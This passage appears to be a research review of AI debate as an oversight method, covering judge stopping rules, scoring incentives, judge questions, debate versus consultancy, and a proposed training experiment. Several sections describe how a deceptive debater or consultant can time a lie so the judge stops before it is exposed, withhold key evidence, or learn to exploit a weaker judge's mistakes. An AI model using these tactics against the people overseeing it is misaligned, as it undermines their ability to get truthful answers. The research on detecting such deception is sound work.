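The same aversion to risk discourages lying. Suppose a lie raises a debater's probability from 50% to 99% if the judge believes it, and lowers it to 1% if the opponent exposes it. The debater gains about 1 point if the lie works and loses 5.6 if it is exposed, so lying raises the expected score only if it works more than 85% of the time. A designer could make the game zero-sum by giving each debater their own logarithmic score minus their opponent's. The debaters would then have no shared interest in a draw, but lying would raise the expected score whenever it worked more than half the time.

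Debaters face no penalty for extra rounds. Michael and colleagues decided against one because it would give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by making a worse argument.

### Judges who stop too early

When people debated and the judge chose the wrong answer, Michael and colleagues classed the ending as premature in 33% of cases. In 25% of these mistaken debates, the judge decided after a single round. The opening statements are simultaneous, so neither debater had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could answer the argument that had changed the judge's mind.

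The published percentages are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so this third is only about eight debates. We can't tell how much early stopping contributed without also knowing how often judges stopped just as early and were right.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judging another round took time and effort that their scoring rule didn't account for. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so a better score improved only a judge's place in the ranking.

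Overconfidence probably contributed too. Judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate were right 88% of the time. A judge who claims to be 99% sure expects to gain at most 0.08 bits by continuing. If such judges are actually right 88% of the time, they could gain 0.53 bits, enough to justify ten more rounds if those rounds settled the question.

As a remedy, Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first round or after changing sides. They also propose rewarding right answers more generously. The compulsory wait commits the judge to keep listening even when stopping looks better. It could make some debates very long, because a judge surprised by every new argument would keep changing sides and could never stop.

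The same people sometimes stopped too late. The averages for each type of session show how much they gained by continuing:

| Who argued | Rounds | Bits learned per round | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| One person, as a consultant | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| One copy of GPT-4, as a consultant | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

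Judges learned enough per round to more than offset the 0.05 deducted from their score only in debates between people. In the other three settings, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and stopping. In feedback sessions, the participants concluded that a judge who isn't learning much should consider ending the debate with low confidence.

### The last word

A judge who ends the debate too soon also gives an advantage to whoever spoke last. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters can make much bolder claims when they are certain the opponent won't get a chance to react.

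In feature debate, the second speaker's advantage equals the distance between the two answers, provided both are optimal. If the judge's final belief is 0.2 or 0.6 depending on who speaks last, this advantage can be as large as 0.4. The gap also limits the debate's accuracy. Both 0.2 and 0.6 are optimal answers, and the truth can't be close to both, so the worst possible error is at least half the gap, or 0.2.

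Randomising the order makes the game fair to the debaters but does not remove this error. Kovařík and Carey add that in some real debates the first speaker may have the advantage, because they can frame the question or anchor the judge's estimate.

Letting the judge choose when to stop can weaken the advantage of speaking last, because nobody knows in advance which turn is final. Michael and colleagues recommend always giving debaters an incentive to argue as if the opponent might get another turn. Suppose a lie scores 1 if the debate ends before the opponent can reply and −1 otherwise, while an honest argument scores 0. Lying then has a higher expected score than honesty only if the judge is more than 50% likely to stop right after the lie.

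This protection depends on the judge being hard to predict. The New York debaters could see the judge's probabilities and knew how the scoring worked. A debater with a lie good enough to push the judge above 99.4% could expect the debate to end before anyone exposed it. A judge who stops once they feel sure therefore gives the last word to whichever debater first convinces them, which Irving and colleagues' rule was meant to prevent. Debater B has the better opportunity to exploit this, because B speaks last in every round after the opening.

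### Stopping early without changing the winner

A judge can sometimes stop a debate early and be certain that the rest wouldn't have changed the winner. Kovařík and Carey give a rule for when this is possible in debates where every argument is an independent piece of evidence, such as a survey reply.

The rule uses log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

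$$\beta = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In base-2 log-odds, a probability of 50% is 0, 80% is 2 and 20% is −2. Each independent piece of evidence for yes adds a fixed amount and each piece for no subtracts a fixed amount, so the judge can keep a running total.

If the debaters always present their strongest remaining evidence first, each debater's arguments can't get stronger as the debate goes on. Say the yes side leads by 2.0 with three rounds left, and the other side's last argument was worth 0.5. The other side can then add at most 1.5, so yes will still lead by at least 0.5, and the judge can stop and declare the same winner as a full debate would. With four rounds left, the trailing side could still tie, so the judge should continue.

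In this example one debater has answered 0 and the other 1, so the lead changes when the judge's belief crosses 50%. For other answers, it changes at the midpoint between them. If the answers are 0.4 and 0.8, the midpoint is 0.6, or 0.58 in log-odds. A judge whose belief is 2.0 in log-odds is then only 1.42 above the midpoint and can't stop with three rounds left.

The rule also gives debaters a reason to start with their best evidence, because a trailing debater who saves a strong argument for the end may never get to make it.

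A lead of 2.0 means the judge is only 80% sure. If the trailing debater adds the full 1.5 and the leader adds nothing, the judge's belief falls to 59%. The winner would be the same, but a judge whose score depends on an accurate probability might still want to hear the remaining rounds.

The rule guarantees only that stopping early gives the same result as the planned debate, which may itself be too short. In the earlier example, three strong arguments each divide the odds of yes by 3 and 100 weak ones each multiply them by 1.1, so yes is almost certainly right. In a debate of three rounds, no leads by 1.45 bits after the first, and yes can add at most 0.28 bits in the other two. The rule therefore lets the judge stop after one round and pick the wrong winner. In a debate of 100 rounds, the judge has to listen until yes takes the lead in round 35, and can stop there because no has run out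 of arguments.

Kovařík and Carey also show how to estimate the remaining error when the judge knows how many features matter. Suppose twelve features matter, the debaters have revealed ten, and neither debater's last argument moved the log-odds by more than 0.5. The two hidden features can move the log-odds by at most 1.0 in either direction. If the log-odds are now 2.0, the right probability must be between 67% and 89%.

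None of this works when later arguments can matter more than earlier ones. In the stalling example, revealing one feature dropped the judge's belief to 0 and revealing its fix restored it. A judge who ended the debate between those two steps would have been certain of the wrong answer.

### A model judge that kept going

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* reports experiments in which a language model decided when to stop the debate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 relatively easy questions from the same collection that the New York researchers used. After each round, the judge could continue or vote, until the fifth, when the prompt required it to vote.

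The judge nearly always continued to the fifth round, although instructed to use as few rounds as possible. Its probabilities stayed close together for four rounds and moved apart only in the fifth, after the reminder. Its decisions seem to have resulted more from the deadline than from the arguments.

Two published transcripts fit this explanation. In one, the judge gave each answer 50% after each of the first four rounds and then voted 70% to 30%, although the debaters had mostly repeated themselves. In the other, the judge's probability for the leading answer rose from 50% to 70%, then fell to 60% at the vote. Both debaters had offered the same quotation in each of the last three rounds. A 500-character limit cut off many of their statements mid-sentence, so the judge may have kept asking for evidence the debaters had no room to give.

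The experiments also tested whether randomness would help. In one version, each debater saw the judge's probabilities with random errors added. In another, the debaters chose their words more randomly. Combining the two raised the share of correct verdicts compared with ordinary debate (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared three versions with ordinary debate and used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction.

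These runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, and newer models may stop more sensibly. But even a strong judge doesn't always benefit from hearing more. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, when the researchers didn't assign the judge a belief, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A judge that debates mislead would do best to answer without reading any arguments. The entropy rule can't identify such a judge, because it relies on the judge's own estimate of how much there is to learn.

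A designer can calculate how much judging is needed from the structure of the argument, so that the judge doesn't have to feel sure before stopping. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the number of repetitions depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors. An argument with three levels needs about 300 repetitions if its sensitivity is 4, but 35 are enough if its sensitivity is 2. This method works only if the estimate of sensitivity is right.

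*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a person supervises a single AI system and finds oversight burdensome. It proves that a person who strategically minimizes oversight can still have safety guarantees under certain structural conditions. A debate judge faces a harder version of this problem, because the value of another round depends on two debaters who are both trying to influence when the judge stops.

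## Experiments with judges who can ask questions

To measure what a judge's questions add, researchers have to run the same kind of debate with a judge who can ask and with one who can't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this with both human and model judges. Other experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may be defending the wrong answer, talks to a judge who can ask questions. Those comparisons also change the number of debaters, so they can't show what the questions alone contribute:

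| Comparison | Judge in debate | Judge in the other condition | What a difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate with and without questions | Can ask | Silent | The questions |
| Michael and colleagues, debate and consultancy | Can ask | Can ask | The second debater |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), debate and consultancy | Silent | Can ask | The second debater and the loss of questions, combined |

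### One kind of debate, two kinds of judge

Khan and colleagues took reading comprehension questions from the same collection as the New York researchers, and again only the debaters could read the story. Each debate was between the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. Debaters could quote the story, and a program told the judge which quotations matched the text.

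Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, up to 150 words each. To make them more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 candidate arguments for every turn and had another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. A silent judge read the finished transcript and decided. An active judge could also write a message, which both debaters saw, after each of the first two rounds, for example to ask one debater a question or point out what was still unclear.

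The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and, after training and a trial period, kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They ignored accuracy on the hard questions, because a supervisor who needs debate wouldn't have the right answers to check against. Each judge then worked through 47 questions, divided among debate and consultancy, both with and without questions from the judge. The judges gave 953 verdicts in total.

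Khan and colleagues found that judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates, whether or not they could ask questions. Being able to ask questions also made no significant difference to the judges' confidence or calibration. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

In both kinds of debate, judges were somewhat underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. In silent debates, judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. The New York judges, by contrast, were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Procedure may partly explain the difference, because Khan and colleagues had their judges practise calibration for an hour or two and didn't let them report more than 95%.

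The equal accuracy is only weak evidence that questions make no difference. If the judges gave about 240 verdicts in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of debate is about six percentage points either way. Letting judges ask questions could have halved their mistakes or increased them by half, and the experiment might not have detected it. The true margin may be wider, because this calculation assumes the verdicts are independent, but the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions throughout.

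The judges had room to improve. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge read a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts averaged out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. At least in this experiment, adding judges raised accuracy more than letting them ask questions did, though it also took more human time.

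### Why the questions may not have helped

Khan and colleagues call the result surprising, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. They read the transcript of every debate that ended in a wrong verdict, about 57 in all, and recorded what had gone wrong. A debate could have several causes of error:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|
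| The honest debater chose poor quotations | 67% |
| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent's arguments adequately | 26% |
| Quotations could hardly show that the right answer was right | 26% |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25% |
| The honest debater didn't address the judge's concerns | 5% |

The honest debater often failed to quote a passage from the story that would have settled the question. A judge who has read only the debaters' excerpts doesn't know the passage exists. Feature debate has the same problem when the judge has to pick among 100 hidden features without knowing which ones matter. The judge can ask for better evidence in general terms, but the debater may overlook the passage again.

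The format also limited how much questions could help. In the feature debates with questions, each reply added a fact to those already revealed. Here the debaters had the same three rounds and 150 words whether or not the judge asked anything, so a reply took the place of an argument. If the honest debater would have used those words for the best remaining evidence, the judge gained nothing by asking for something else. A question could still help if it made the dishonest debater address something relevant. But debaters could answer poorly or not answer, and judges could write only two messages per debate.

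### When a model asks the questions

Khan and colleagues ran a larger version with 400 questions and no human participants. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the judge's messages during the debates, and several language models, including GPT-4-Turbo, then gave verdicts on the same transcripts. None of them did better when the debate included questions, and accuracy was lower than in silent debate. The best judges still had room to improve. On the questions from the human experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time in silent debate and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story.

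In this experiment, GPT-4-Turbo chose the questions for the weaker judges, so Claude 2.1, for example, couldn't ask about an argument it had misunderstood. The people in the main experiment asked their own questions and then gave the verdict. Both results also depend on models from 2023, and a current model might ask better questions or give better answers.

A judge's messages can also influence whoever reads the transcript later. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the debates from the human experiment, but less so when the transcripts included the human judge's messages. Khan and colleagues think the model was probably influenced by hints in those messages. When they used the New York debates to train another model to judge, they removed the human judge's final message, because judges often wrote which answer they were leaning towards.

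### What consultancy measures

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to represent a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models using people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, they may train the model merely to sound truthful. In consultancy, the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser is right no more often than one who guesses. A real model might be right much more often, so accuracy in consultancy doesn't predict how often people would be right in ordinary use.

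The experiment had 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and quoted 61% as much text from the story. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the maximum amount judges had to read per round was the same in both conditions.

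In every round, the judge could write up to 750 characters. The rules suggested asking questions, explaining how the judge understood the debate so far, or telling a debater what they still had to prove. Judges could do the same in consultancy, so the difference of ten percentage points shows what a second debater adds for a judge who can already ask questions. It doesn't show how accurate a silent judge would have been. A silent judge might also have been right in 84% of debates, in which case the questions added nothing, or in only 70%, in which case they added more than the second debater did.

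The pilot debates, in which judges were silent, come closest to a comparison between silent and active judges. However, Michael and colleagues changed who ended the debate at the same time as they let the judge speak, so either change could have made the difference. The comparison with consultancy isn't perfectly controlled either, because they began collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June, when the participants had more practice.

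Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a difference using a newer model and the best of 16 arguments at each turn. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and model judges were right in 76% and 54%. These models are now old, but the different results suggest that debate between AI systems needs debaters who can at least find the right evidence.

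### Questioning someone who hides evidence

Judges' questions don't always expose a consultant who is defending the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of these cases, a consultant defending the wrong answer had withheld the key evidence and the judge had failed to draw it out. Judges often asked for passages that might count against the consultant's answer. When the consultant offered none, they couldn't tell whether no such passages existed or the consultant was hiding them.

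As with Bob's hotel certificate, the remedy is an opponent, because a second debater who has read the story can quote the passage that the first one left out. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 52% of wrong verdicts in consultancy were due to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of wrong verdicts.

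Being able to ask questions also didn't protect judges from more persuasive consultants. As Khan and colleagues chose each argument from a larger set of candidates, GPT-4-Turbo became more accurate at judging debates but less accurate at judging consultancies. Its accuracy on consultancies fell because the selection made consultants more persuasive when they argued for the wrong answer than when they argued for the right one.

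Model judges became more accurate when consultancy ran for up to six rounds, but extra rounds of debate didn't help them. Khan and colleagues suspect that a model that keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant. Consistent with this, consultants became less persuasive over the rounds, whether they were defending the right answer or the wrong one. But each extra round brought new evidence as well as a new question, so the questions may not be the cause.

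Who asks the questions may also matter. In the version of consultancy where the human judge only read the exchange, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. Debate's advantage over this version was clearly significant (p = 0.001), but its advantage over the version where people asked their own questions was barely significant (p = 0.048). Since accuracy in debate was the same in both cases, people may have been better than GPT-4-Turbo at questioning consultants. The evidence for this is weak, because Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions of consultancy.

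### Newer results

In the 2026 human experiment by Carro and colleagues, only the judges in consultancy could ask questions.

| | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 → 68 |
| Questioned a consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 → 73 |

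People who questioned a consultant changed their answers more often than debate judges did, but they switched to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. This is expected if judges tend to believe the consultant, since half of the consultants were defending the wrong answer. These judges also gained more confidence than the debate judges, without becoming more accurate. The two groups' final accuracies differ by nine percentage points, with a margin of error of about fifteen. The debate judges' larger improvement is better evidence for debate than this difference, although they also started from a lower level.

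Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern when the researchers instructed it to hold a belief about the topic. After it questioned a consultant, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% if the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% if it was false. After it read a debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% if the belief was true and fell if it was false. Questioning a consultant therefore weakened the model's beliefs, whether they were right or wrong, while reading a debate strengthened them. Without an instructed belief, the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% in consultancy, about as much as it did in debate.

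These results show that letting a judge ask questions doesn't make up for having only one adviser. They don't show whether the questions helped, because no judge read a consultancy without being able to ask any. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' experiment, there was no hidden story, and the topics were real technologies that many judges already had an opinion about. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. If so, questions might also be more useful for filling a gap in the judge's knowledge than for correcting a false belief, since a judge who is confidently wrong may see no reason to ask.

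Debate has done less well in other studies without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found debate gives little advantage over letting the judge answer directly, and can lower accuracy if the judge is much weaker than the debaters or is the same model. They also cite Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both findings are about whether hearing from debaters helps at all, but a judge who gains nothing from their arguments probably gains little from questioning them.

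### How far this is from equilibrium play

The theory describes debaters who know the judge's question policy and respond to it as well as they can. In the experiments with hidden stories, two design features prevent this.

In these experiments, the researchers assign the answers. Debaters who are assigned an answer can't switch to the true one when they expect questions, so a question can only inform the judge. In the debate about whether two features are both 1, a judge who asks 40% of the time becomes more confident of the truth on average. This would look like a success in an experiment with assigned answers, but debaters who chose their own answers would still both say ½. A judge who asks 60% of the time gains only a little more confidence, but debaters who chose freely would then always give the true answer. Assigning answers can therefore make questions look either more or less useful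 than they would be in the full game.

Most of the debaters also had no chance to learn. Khan and colleagues wrote their debaters' prompts in advance and didn't train the debaters to win. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is a weak substitute for training, and it favors arguments suited to a judge who won't ask anything further. The model that ranked the arguments was shown each one next to a placeholder in which the opponent only insisted on being right, so the ranking wasn't set up to penalize an argument that couldn't withstand the judge's next question.

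The debaters also weren't as deceptive as they could have been. Language models trained with human feedback tend to be honest, and in early tests those assigned the wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced this by rewriting the prompts and using wrong answers with some support in the story. But if dishonest debaters still argue poorly, a silent judge already catches most of them, which leaves fewer mistakes for questions to correct. Both the judge's accuracy and the value of the questions could be quite different with debaters that had learned to deceive.

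The people in New York were probably closer to equilibrium. Michael and colleagues say they wanted to get as near to a Nash equilibrium as a small amount of data allowed, so they told everyone the right answer after each debate to help them improve. Participants didn't learn who else was in a debate until it was over, so debaters couldn't prepare for a particular judge, but they could learn how judges in the group usually behaved and what they tended to ask. This made the judge much like a chance player for the debaters. Unfortunately, these were the experiments with no silent judge for comparison.

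When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations and left only the debaters' own words, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately. It judged more accurately with only the quotations than with both. This agrees with the analysis of cheap talk, in which a judge learns nothing from debaters who know the answer unless there is something to check. The judge's questions in these experiments may therefore help mainly when they lead a debater to give another quotation.

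Training can change how debaters behave towards a judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies that trained debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Asking questions might make such a judge harder to exploit or just reveal more of its weaknesses, depending on how the debaters adapt.

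### An experiment that would test the theory

Testing the theory requires debaters that have learned what to expect from the judge. Researchers could make several copies of one model and train each pair of copies with a different judge. One judge would stay silent. The others would ask a question in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of debates, and each would keep the same rate throughout training. Each debater would choose its own answer, and both could choose the same one.

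The silent judge's debaters should get an extra turn whenever an active judge would have asked something. Otherwise, any improvement might come from reading more evidence. The researchers could then test each trained pair against both kinds of judge, without any further training:

| | Judge stays silent in the test | Judge asks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters trained with a silent judge | Starting point | Adds what the judge learns from the replies |
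| Debaters trained with an active judge | Adds what debaters do because they expect questions | Adds both |

Existing comparisons are closest to the top row. The first column would show whether debaters become more truthful just because the judge might ask a question, as they can in the two-feature debate.

That small debate would be a good first experiment because its equilibrium is known. The debaters' answer should jump from ½ to 1 when the probability that the judge asks a question passes one half. If trained debaters didn't show this jump, it would be hard to learn much about equilibrium from their debates about a long story.

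In the longer debates, the researchers would also need to vary how the judge chooses questions. A judge who follows up the latest alarming claim should teach debaters to make such claims, while one who works through a prewritten list should not. To see how close the debaters are to equilibrium, the researchers could freeze a trained pair and train a new debater against one of them. If the new debater soon wins much more than half of its debates, the frozen one still had exploitable weaknesses.

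The experiment would have to be large. If silent judges are right 88% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 93% requires about 530 debates in each condition, and the same chance of detecting an improvement to 91% requires about 1,600. The final phase of Khan and colleagues' human experiment had 953 verdicts across four conditions. Researchers could use model judges for the training and most of the tests, then have people judge only the conditions where the models' results differed most.
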